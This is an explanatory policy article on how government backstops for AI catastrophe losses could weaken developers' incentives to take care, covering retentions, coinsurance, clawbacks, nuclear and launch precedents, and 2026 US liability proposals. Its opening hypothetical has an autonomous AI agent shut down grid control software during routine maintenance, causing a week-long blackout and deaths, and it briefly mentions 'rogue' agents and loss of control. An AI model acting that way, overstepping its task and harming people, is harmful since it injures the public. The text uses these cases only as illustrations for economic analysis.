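# Keeping AI developers exposed to loss under a public backstop: deductibles, coinsurance and clawbacks

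## What is a public backstop for AI catastrophes, and why might it weaken deterrence?

A public backstop is a government's legal commitment to pay catastrophe losses above a set amount. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism, and since 2024 several authors have proposed one for catastrophes caused by AI systems. It would mainly apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A backstop would help ensure that victims of a very large accident are compensated. But it would also reduce the developer's share of the losses, and a company that expects someone else to pay for its worst accidents has less reason to prevent them.

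### One accident, from injury to payment

Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent, a model that plans and acts with little supervision, to companies that run electricity grids. While doing routine maintenance one winter night, the agent shuts down control software across several states, and the power stays off for a week. People die, factories lose equipment, and the damage comes to $30 billion.

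Liability is the legal duty to pay for that damage. The victims sue, and a court decides whether the developer owes them anything. Under a negligence rule, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they need to prove only that its product caused the harm. Suppose they win the full $30 billion.

Under an insurance contract bought beforehand, the developer pays a premium and the insurer pays claims of this sort up to a limit, here $500 million. That would be a large policy today. Gregory Allen writes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, and that specialty AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests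 to exclude AI damage from ordinary corporate policies.

The developer owes everything above the insurer's $500 million. It pays out its $10 billion in assets and goes bankrupt, leaving $19.5 billion of the judgment unpaid. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Damages beyond its assets do not deter it. The developer's owners would have lost the same $10 billion if the blackout had cost $300 billion.

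Indemnification here is a promise to pay damages for which the developer is liable. Suppose Congress had promised to indemnify the developer for everything above $1 billion. That figure is the attachment point, the size of loss at which the government starts to pay. The first $1 billion is the developer's retention, or deductible, and in this example its insurer covers half of it.

| Who bears the $30 billion | No backstop | Free backstop above $1 billion |
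|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Victims | $19.5 billion | nothing |
| Taxpayers | nothing | $29 billion |

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else bears the loss. Of the taxpayers' $29 billion in the table, $19.5 billion goes to victims whom the developer could never have paid, so that part changes little about what the developer has at stake. The other $9.5 billion is money the developer would have lost without the backstop, and it creates most of the moral hazard. With half a billion dollars at risk instead of $10 billion, the developer may no longer find some safeguards worth buying.

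Most of the devices that might accompany a backstop try to restore some of that exposure. Coinsurance makes the developer pay a percentage of the loss above its retention; at 10 percent, the developer would owe $2.9 billion of the Treasury's $29 billion. A retrospective assessment charges every firm in the industry after one of them causes a large loss. With recourse, the government pays victims and then recovers the money from the developer, sometimes by taking over the victims' legal claims (subrogation). Forfeiture removes a developer's right to indemnification, or its liability cap, for a safety violation. Experience rating adjusts what a firm pays for cover based on its record of losses or incidents, which may include near misses that could have caused serious harm. A clawback recovers pay that executives have already received, and extended shareholder liability makes shareholders pay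 some company debts beyond what they invested.

### Who proposes a backstop

The AI version of this idea goes back to a short workshop paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), which proposed an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" that every developer would have to join before training a model above a threshold of computing power. The developer would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify the developer. Trout prefers this to public reinsurance, in which the government insures the insurers, because the fee falls directly on the firm that creates the risk.

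The fee gives developers a reason to take care before any accident happens. If experts put the chance of the imagined blackout at one in a thousand, the government's $29 billion promise should add $29 million to the fee. A developer that halved the chance would save $14.5 million, even if it could never have paid $29 billion in court. A correctly priced backstop could therefore produce more care than no backstop at all, because it charges for losses that a judgment-proof firm would otherwise ignore. Trout describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others.

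The scheme then depends on setting the right price. Trout thinks a government agency would struggle to learn what developers know about their own models, so he would have the agency put a value on the harm in each disaster scenario and take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer, and the method gives higher rewards to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly therefore does best by answering honestly too.

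Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests offering very large rewards for informative answers, or excluding a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. But under the second remedy, each developer could raise its competitors' fees by reporting high risks. He relies on a large majority of respondents being independent, and on fines for collusion, to keep the estimates accurate. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

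A harder problem is what the fee would measure. Trout criticizes the indemnity fees for American nuclear plants, which the government set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster for a model of a given compute. Economists of law distinguish care, how safely a firm does something, from activity, how much of it the firm does. A fee on compute alone would affect activity, here how far and fast a developer scales, but would reward care little more than the nuclear fee did. Trout mentions individualized fees, which could reward care, but says little about how the agency would calculate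 them. The revenue would go back to the industry as matching funds for safety research, with a bigger public top-up for projects that more developers support.

By July 2026 Trout was at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and was corresponding author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with 36 co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. The report deals mostly with ordinary commercial cover, and Trout and colleagues think private policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030. For extreme cases involving biological or nuclear weapons, collapse of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over AI systems, they want purpose-built institutions. These might include a mutual (an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers), catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose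 money when a disaster strikes), special liability rules and government backstops.

The report gives two reasons to expect private insurance to fail for the largest losses. First, more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could hurt thousands of policyholders at once, whereas insurers rely on losses arriving at different times. Second, insurers may withdraw just after a disaster, as they did from terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, when construction stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground. The report estimates that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output.

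Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS sets out steps for Congress to create a backstop. The government would start with a national database of AI incidents, so that the backstop's design could draw on loss data. State and federal officials would then map which losses insurers actually refuse to cover. Congress would settle the design only after these steps, using a layered program modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear liability cover. Under that act, each nuclear operator carries a first layer of cover, the whole industry funds a second through retrospective assessments, and the federal government backs both. Allen prefers this to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares terrorism losses with private insurers. He notes that the AIUC report describes the terrorism program as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence of moral hazard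 from it.

Allen would also have the statute define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. He cites the drug company Merck as a warning. Merck fought its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and the parties did not settle until January 2024.

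A backstop can create moral hazard even if it never pays out, which one of his arguments overlooks. He writes that if private insurers turn out to manage AI risk well, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. But a developer can take more risk from the day Congress makes the promise, and a program that has paid out nothing may already have changed how the company trains and releases its models.

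Some of these authors have a commercial or institutional interest in the result. A public layer above private cover would limit what insurers like AIUC could lose in a catastrophe and make their product easier to sell. The nonprofit Fathom funded the CSIS paper, which also recommends that governments license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom developed that idea and promotes it in state legislatures, and one of its staff co-wrote the AIUC report. The case for a backstop therefore comes largely from people who want an insurance market to develop beneath it, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

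The backstop was still a recommendation in September 2026, when Allen was asking Congress to prepare one. The federal draft he discusses most closely, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers and would set rules for reporting incidents. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, keeps the licensed verifiers.

### The American argument over liability in late 2026

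The Trump administration has moved in nearly the opposite direction. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, he accused the AI companies of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and said that the government would not supply one and that the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

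A shield removes the victims' claim, while a backstop leaves the claim in place and pays it. Bessent's reasoning applies to both, though, because he also rejected the idea that the government should take over responsibility from the companies. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, shares Bessent's view that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

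This position is attractive because it needs no new agency and no estimate of anybody's risk. Courts award damages based on what happened. Its weak point is current law. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in a software agent acting on its own. Blame may also fall on the business that deployed the agent instead of the company that built the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who expects that courts applying current law would rarely hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, though nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Calo still thinks negligence suits can push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out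 that a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston is less hopeful. He said an AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Several members of Congress want to close that gap. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A narrower bill on hacking from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would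 make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on what their models can do. Hawley's call for new rules sets him against much of his own party and the White House (Roll Call 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

Strict liability under the CLAIM Act would help the blackout victims win their case, but the developer would still have only $10 billion to pay them, so the judgment-proof problem would remain.

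### Compulsory insurance, and doubts about insurers

Weil's own proposal, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), is to make developers buy liability insurance. Weil argues that private verifiers whom developers choose and pay will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to look closely, charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate and require repairs as a condition of cover. Developers would get no legal immunity in exchange. Weil says the system is meant to make a developer slow down or change course if it cannot afford the premium for a risky project.

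Weil limits the claim to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he accepts that no pool of private money could cover a loss of that size. An insurer facing such a loss is judgment-proof too, so its premium will hardly reflect the danger. Above the insurable range, he allows for shared liability among developers and for public backstops. He also thinks precautions against moderate accidents, such as better containment during testing, make the worst ones less likely.

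For extreme risks, Weil has long favored punitive damages after near misses, large enough to charge the developer for the catastrophe it nearly caused. Trout objects that such awards may violate constitutional limits on punitive damages and that juries would estimate the risks erratically. A developer might also consider spending on lawyers a safer investment than improving its safeguards. Trout's fee avoids the courts but relies on a survey to estimate the risks.

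There is also a dispute over how much insurers make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom CSIS counts among the sharpest academic skeptics of using insurance to regulate AI, studied cyber insurance and concluded that regulators should require standardized incident data rather than wait for insurers to produce it. Allen concedes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether its customers were secure. If AI insurance develops the same way, compulsory cover would compensate more victims without making developers much safer. A public backstop that relied on the insurers covering losses below it to police developers would then have the same weakness.

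The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument concerns the supply of cover, and it is a good reason not to rush into a public program for ordinary losses. It is weaker for a single failure that hits thousands of policyholders at once.

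### Bailouts that nobody has promised

The positions that do without a public layer all assume that the government will stay out if it says beforehand that it will. Trout disagrees, arguing that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to disaster victims or to letting a critical industry fail, so taxpayers already carry the risk.

Before the blackout, a Treasury Secretary gains by promising never to pay, because the promise keeps the developer careful. After the blackout, the promise can no longer prevent the harm. Families have gone without compensation and other companies depend on the developer's models, so paying looks better than refusing. The developer's managers and lenders can predict this. Bessent has refused about as plainly as an official can, but his refusals do not bind a later secretary or a frightened Congress. Congress created the terrorism program, for example,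 after the attacks, when insurers had already pulled out.

Compensating victims and rescuing the developer affect deterrence differently, though Trout's argument doesn't separate them. If the government covers the blackout victims' $19.5 billion shortfall but lets the company go bankrupt, the company's owners still lose everything they had in it, so they still have a reason to be careful. Deterrence weakens when the government saves the company. Any estimate of how likely the government is to rescue an AI developer is a guess. A rescue is more tempting because a few providers dominate the market, but a bankrupt developer's models and data centers would still exist, and a rival could buy them.

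An unspoken backstop also has no retention, fee or conditions, which is the best argument for writing one into law. But a written backstop can weaken deterrence more than an unspoken one. Suppose the developer's managers put the chance of a rescue at 40 percent. They then expect to lose $6 billion of the company's $10 billion in an accident like the blackout. A free statutory backstop above $1 billion would cut that expected loss to $0.5 billion by guaranteeing the rescue. To leave the developer at least as careful as before, the backstop's other terms would have to restore about $5.5 billion of exposure, through charges before an accident or payments after it.

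Those terms would also have to be enforced after a catastrophe. A government that is unwilling to let a developer fail may find it just as hard to collect a payment that would bankrupt it, or to deny it cover for breaking a safety rule while victims are waiting for compensation.

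## How does bearing part of a loss change what a developer does?

A company that minimizes its costs spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Its expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by the amount the company itself would pay. Moral hazard arises because a company that pays only part of the damage saves less from each safety improvement and so stops spending sooner.

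The Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out much of this theory in a series of papers on accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts it in two short expressions. Let x be the cost of the care a party takes, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the party's assets. Society's costs are lowest when the party minimizes

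x + p(x) × h

But nobody can pay more than they own, so the party minimizes

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The parties in this model are individuals, though Shavell expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms. A firm that could cause several kinds of accident adds up chance times payment for each kind.

### An invented developer

The blackout example had only one accident, so this one compares large and small accidents. It uses an invented developer with $100 billion of reachable assets, meaning cash, equipment and anything else a court could seize for victims. The developer is strictly liable, has no insurance and cares only about its average profit. Each year, three accidents each have a small chance of happening.

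| Yearly chance | Damage | Society's expected loss | Developer would pay | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $0.04 billion | $2 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Total | | $1.29 billion | | $0.39 billion |

The developer has the right incentives for the two smaller accidents because it would pay for them in full. The whole $0.9 billion gap comes from the trillion-dollar accident, where the developer could pay for only a tenth of the damage.

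The judgment-proof problem arises when a firm can cause more damage than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) illustrates it with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. Since the utility can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and may then spend too little on running it safely. Shavell proves that under strict liability a firm's care rises with its assets, and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

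### Chance, size and scale

A developer can make an accident less likely, for example by testing an agent for longer before releasing it. It can limit the damage from an accident by capping the number of power grids one agent controls, or by building a fast way to shut the agent off. It can also operate at a smaller scale, by training smaller models or releasing them to fewer customers. The table gives the yearly value of some of these steps for the invented developer, assuming that halving its scale would halve the chance of every accident.

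| Step | Saves society | Saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the $50 billion accident | $125 million | $125 million |
| Halve the chance of the $1 trillion accident | $500 million | $50 million |
| Halve the damage from the $1 trillion accident | $500 million | nothing |
| Halve the scale of the business | $645 million | $195 million |

The developer has least reason to limit the size of its worst accident. A shutdown system that turned a trillion-dollar disaster into a $500 billion one would save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. It would gain only if the system brought the damage below $100 billion. Shavell's 1986 and 2005 papers treat the size of the harm as fixed, so they don't discuss this choice, but the conclusion follows from the same formula.

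A developer's care depends on how much adding a safeguard would reduce its expected loss, while its scale depends on how its whole expected loss compares with the profit from growing. Suppose that doubling its scale would double the chance of every accident, bring in another $800 million a year and benefit nobody else. The developer would expand, because its expected loss would rise by only $390 million. Society's expected loss would rise by $1.29 billion, so the expansion would do more harm than good. Scaling might also make the worst accident bigger. If the damage from that accident grew from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, the developer's expected loss wouldn't change.

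### Why negligence rules barely reach scale

These figures assume strict liability, but negligence is the more common rule in American and European accident law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two using drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take proper care owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so they consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, even though every extra mile puts somebody at risk. Strictly liable drivers pay for every injury they cause, so they have a reason to drive less as well as carefully. With businesses, the effect works through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers set fares that leave out the cost of accidents, so their customers take too many rides.

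Suppose the invented developer has taken all the care a court would call reasonable, and the accidents in the first table are the remaining risk. Its expected liability under a negligence rule is then zero. If it doubles in scale, its potential victims' expected losses also double, but its expected liability stays at zero. In practice courts make mistakes, so a careful developer would still face some liability, but much less than $0.39 billion a year.

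Courts could in principle treat excessive scale as carelessness, but Shavell thinks they would struggle because they would have to decide how much a person ought to drive or an industry ought to produce. In an AI case, a court could find out whether a developer had run a standard test before releasing a model, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether the country would have been better off with a model half the size.

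Firms also neglect anything else that courts leave out of reasonable care. Shavell gives the example of research into safety technology. If courts ask only whether a firm used existing precautions, the firm has too little reason to invent better ones. This is a serious weakness for AI, where methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that safety regulation has a similar gap, since a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk.

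Negligence does have one advantage over strict liability when a firm is judgment-proof. Suppose a safeguard costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of the trillion-dollar accident. Under strict liability, it saves the invented developer $50 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. If courts instead apply a negligence rule and count the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that buys it owes nothing for the accident. That saves the developer its full $100 million of expected loss, so it buys the safeguard. At $200 million, the developer would refuse under either rule, although the safeguard would still save society $500 million.

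A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses this ranking when care costs money instead of effort, finding that strict liability produces more care than negligence. If a firm goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost the money spent on safety anyway, so the spending effectively costs them slightly less. Shavell notes that this discount shrinks as accidents become less likely. The invented developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy each year, so its discount is a tenth of a cent per dollar and the sums above barely change.

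Under strict liability, however, the utilities that use a developer's agent have less reason to limit how much of the grid they hand over to it, because the developer pays for all the damage from a blackout. In his 1980 paper, Shavell proved that no liability rule based on losses and care can give both injurers and victims the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. This objection to strict liability is stronger when the victims are utilities than when they are families who lose their heating and had no say in using the agent.

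Courts also generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them, so a developer's liability might depend on whether a court took the activity to be training the models or using them.

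### Insurance when nobody can see the care

*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) concludes that the sale of insurance is socially desirable, even though it changes incentives to take care by making accidents cheaper for the people who cause them. The analysis covers parties who can pay what they owe and who buy their cover on a market. The hypothetical developer cannot pay all it might owe and would get its backstop free, so the result gives little support for that backstop.

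Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced moral hazard to actions that the insurer can't observe. An insurer that could see everything its customers did could cover their losses in full and penalize the careless. Without that knowledge, it has to leave customers with part of the loss, which gives them a reason to be careful but also leaves them with risk they would rather have insured. Holmström proved that the best accident policy has a deductible when the insurer can't observe care. He also proved that any additional information about a customer's care, however imperfect, allows a better contract, which is an argument for combining a backstop with audits and incident reports.

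In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) uses break-ins to explain what a deductible should depend on. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The burglary is then evidence of poor precautions, but the value of the stolen goods provides no further evidence about them. The householder should therefore pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay the rest. An AI developer's precautions can affect the size of an accident as well as its chance, so a fixed deductible may give it too little reason to limit the damage.

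Developers also differ from householders in their attitude to risk. Holmström's insured party dislikes risk and so gains from being relieved of it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats companies as typically indifferent to risk, and shareholders who own many stocks can already spread their losses. If that is right, relieving a rich developer of losses it could have paid has little value. Compensation for victims remains the better argument for a backstop.

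### When a backstop lowers exposure, and when it could raise it

Suppose the government offers the hypothetical developer free cover for all damage above $10 billion. The developer would still pay $2 billion for the smallest accident, but only $10 billion for either of the others. Its expected loss would fall by $290 million a year, from $390 million to $100 million. Of that $290 million, $200 million comes from the $50 billion accident, which the developer could have paid for by itself. Halving the chance of that accident would save the developer $25 million a year, down from $125 million without the cover.

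Any of the three accidents would bankrupt a start-up with the same risks but only $1 billion in assets. The chance of at least one is 2.6 percent a year, so the start-up's expected loss without a backstop is $26 million a year. Free cover above $10 billion would not change that figure, because the start-up would run out of money long before the government began to pay.

If the law also required every developer to have $10 billion available for victims, in its own funds or in insurance, the start-up's expected cost would rise to $100 million at a fair premium. The same program would then cut the rich developer's exposure by about three-quarters and almost quadruple the start-up's. Shavell gives a smaller example, in which someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm, so their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of insurance, they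 pay a premium of $5,000.

As in the blackout example, the backstop reduces a developer's exposure only by covering losses the developer could have paid. It can increase exposure only if its conditions make the developer set aside money that would not otherwise have been at risk. The start-up's exposure rises entirely because it must hold funds, and Congress could require that without offering a backstop.

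Developers are unlikely to accept such a duty voluntarily. Shavell explained in 1986 that a judgment-proof party that buys full insurance pays partly for losses its victims would otherwise have borne. Full cover for the trillion-dollar accident would cost the hypothetical developer at least $1 billion a year but relieve it of only $100 million in expected losses.

Compulsory insurance affects care and scale differently. Weil's argument that insurers would make developers more careful holds only if insurers can see how careful a developer is. If they can't, the developer may take less care than it would uninsured. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that must carry a $1 billion policy. Once insured, it may skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

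Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium can discourage scaling. He points out that cyber insurers make money even though they find individual customers hard to assess, and he credits their profits to rough indicators such as a company's size and industry. A premium based on such indicators rises as a developer grows, whether or not the developer is careful. But cyber insurers' profits show only that their premiums cover their claims, not that the premiums have led any customer to do less.

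Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold the money themselves rather than insure. This would keep a developer's own assets at risk, so it would not weaken the incentive to take care as insurance can. It would also exclude firms that could afford the expected harm from their activities but not the largest possible bill. The $10 billion requirement would exclude the start-up even if its models were worth far more to society than the $1.29 billion in harm they were expected to cause each year.

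### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the assets a developer has today, but the developer's owners may have much more to lose. Suppose they expect future profits worth another $200 billion, which a trillion-dollar accident would wipe out by closing the company. That accident would then cost them $300 billion, and their total expected loss would be $590 million a year instead of $390 million. A backstop that kept the company in business would protect those future profits too, so it would weaken the owners' incentives by more than the formula suggests.

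The prospect of future profits can also encourage developers to take risks. Trout describes frontier developers as competing in a winner-take-most race, in which start-ups spend capital at extraordinary rates and promise investors very fast growth. A company that expects to fail unless it gets ahead has less to fear from an accident that would bankrupt it.

Reputation works best when the people at risk are customers. Shavell showed in 1980 that if customers know how dangerous each seller's product is, sellers will take proper care even without liability, because customers will avoid dangerous products. Strangers at risk don't have this influence over sellers. After a catastrophe, the public might turn against every AI company, as it turned against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Trout points out that this creates a free-rider problem. Each developer would suffer from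 a rival's disaster and benefit from a rival's safety work, so each has a reason to let the others pay for safety.

A developer also has some control over its reachable assets, because it can shield assets from liability. If the invented developer did its riskiest work in a separate company with $1 billion in assets, and courts respected the separation, its exposure would fall to that of the start-up.

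Finally, managers act on their own estimate of the chance of an accident. Trout cites research showing that young organizations tend to neglect unlikely but severe risks, and suggests that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates those risks. Suppose the managers of the invented developer think the trillion-dollar accident has a one-in-10,000 chance each year, when the true chance is one in 1,000. They will count $10 million a year of expected loss to the developer instead of $100 million. Making the developer pay ten times as much after an accident would correct the error, but that would take a trillion dollars, which it doesn't have.

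A fee charged before any accident, like the one Trout proposed in 2024, could correct the error if whoever set it had a better estimate. Trout cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can make such estimates with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. But reactors change slowly and resemble one another much more than successive AI models do, so insurers may find it harder to estimate a frontier developer's risk.

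## How large should the developer's own first layer be?

If the government covers losses above the retention for free, a developer pays the damage or the retention, whichever is smaller. The table shows what different retentions would mean each year for the invented developer with $100 billion in assets. This developer faces a 2 percent chance of a $2 billion accident, a 0.5 percent chance of a $50 billion one and a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion one.

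| Retention | Developer's expected loss | Saving from halving the chance of the $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $13 million | $1.25 million |
| $2 billion | $52 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $25 million |
| $50 billion | $340 million | $125 million |
| $100 billion | $390 million | $125 million |

With a $0.5 billion retention, the developer's expected loss is a thirtieth of the $390 million it would be without a backstop. The developer would not spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that halved the chance of the $50 billion accident, even though this would save society $125 million. It would also have little reason to contain an accident once one had started, because all three accidents would cost it the same $0.5 billion.

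Every accident reaches the first $2 billion of retention, so each billion there adds the most to the developer's expected loss, $26 million. Each billion between $2 billion and $50 billion adds $6 million, and each billion between $50 billion and $100 billion adds $1 million.

Raising the retention above $100 billion adds nothing, because the developer has no more money to lose. It can also hurt victims. If the government started paying at $200 billion, the victims of the trillion-dollar accident would collect $100 billion from the developer and $800 billion from the government, and nobody would pay the $100 billion in between.

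For deterrence alone, the best retention is everything the developer owns. If that is $100 billion, the developer has the same incentives as it would without a backstop, and the government still pays the other $900 billion to victims of the worst accident. The argument for a lower figure is that collecting the full amount would bankrupt a company on which thousands of businesses may depend, and officials might waive it. If everybody expects them to, a $100 billion retention deters less than a $10 billion one that the government will collect.

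The attachment point, where the government starts to pay, can be much higher than the developer's retention if an industry pool covers the losses in between. A higher attachment point protects taxpayers, but it makes the developer more careful only to the extent that the developer pays into the pool.

### The nuclear layers

The AI proposals borrow most from the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts for a large power reactor, and the federal rules still had the same limits per site and per reactor in August 2026.

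| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 large reactors, in equal shares of up to $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on the second layer | The same reactors | about $0.8 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | not fixed |

Neither of the two main layers is strictly a retention, because an insurance company pays the first and the operator at fault pays the same share of the second as operators that had no part in the accident. The worst accident would cost the owner of a single reactor $165.9 million in liability, including the surcharge. The law also limits the basic charge to $24.7 million a year, so the owner would have more than six years to pay.

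Nuclear operators have a reason for care beyond liability, because a bad accident destroys the reactor. An AI developer might still have its model and data centers after a catastrophe, so the same liability terms would leave it with less at stake.

No claims have reached the second layer. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 produced the most claims in the program's history, and payments came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

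### What Congress has promised above them

AI papers, such as the one by Trout and colleagues, often describe a third layer that the government pays. CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind the other two layers. The law contains no such commitment for large reactors. If damage exceeds the cap, under the U.S. Code (2022), Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly.

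A later section of the same law sets out the procedure, according to the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* as of July 2026. Once a court finds that damage may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage, one or more compensation plans and suggestions for funding them, which may include a tax on the industry. A plan is approved only if the Senate passes a resolution within 60 days of continuous session. A future Congress could therefore pay everything, pay part, tax the reactor owners or do nothing.

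The confusion is understandable, because every operator of a large reactor does sign an indemnity agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under that agreement, if an operator fails to pay its share of the second layer, the NRC pays it and then recovers the money from the operator. The agreement guarantees only the payments the industry owes and doesn't cover losses beyond them.

The act does contain firm federal promises, but they cover other parties. The NRC must indemnify operators of small reactors for up to $500 million above their required insurance. The Energy Department must indemnify its nuclear contractors, currently up to $16.6 billion, and may decide whether they need any cover of their own. So the private layer is small or optional where the government is bound to pay.

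For a large reactor, the operator's liability stops at the cap even if Congress pays victims nothing beyond it. Congress has promised only to consider further compensation. The Congressional Research Service compares this with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where damage to the public has passed $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest. An AI law that copied these terms would weaken deterrence without guaranteeing the compensation that is the main argument for a backstop.

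Frontier developers have already built their businesses without a cap, so the argument for the nuclear cap applies poorly to them. Supporters of that cap say utilities would not have built reactors without it, which was a serious argument in the 1950s.

### How the government sizes cover for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a separate insurance requirement for each licensed launch. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* rules, it estimates the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The launch company must insure that amount, up to $500 million or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost, whichever is less.

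The government may pay claims above the insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, but Congress can decline to fund this layer, as it can in the nuclear program. The U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* allows payment only if Congress provides the money beforehand or approves a compensation plan afterward. It also excludes willful misconduct by the launch company.

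The FAA's method seems attractive for AI because it starts from the danger of the particular activity, but its $500 million ceiling would make every frontier developer with a risk remotely similar to the invented developer's owe the same amount. Under this method, the invented developer's maximum probable loss would be at least $1 trillion, since a one-in-1,000 accident easily passes the one-in-ten-million test. The regulator would then have to apply the ceiling, however much work it had put into assessing the risk.

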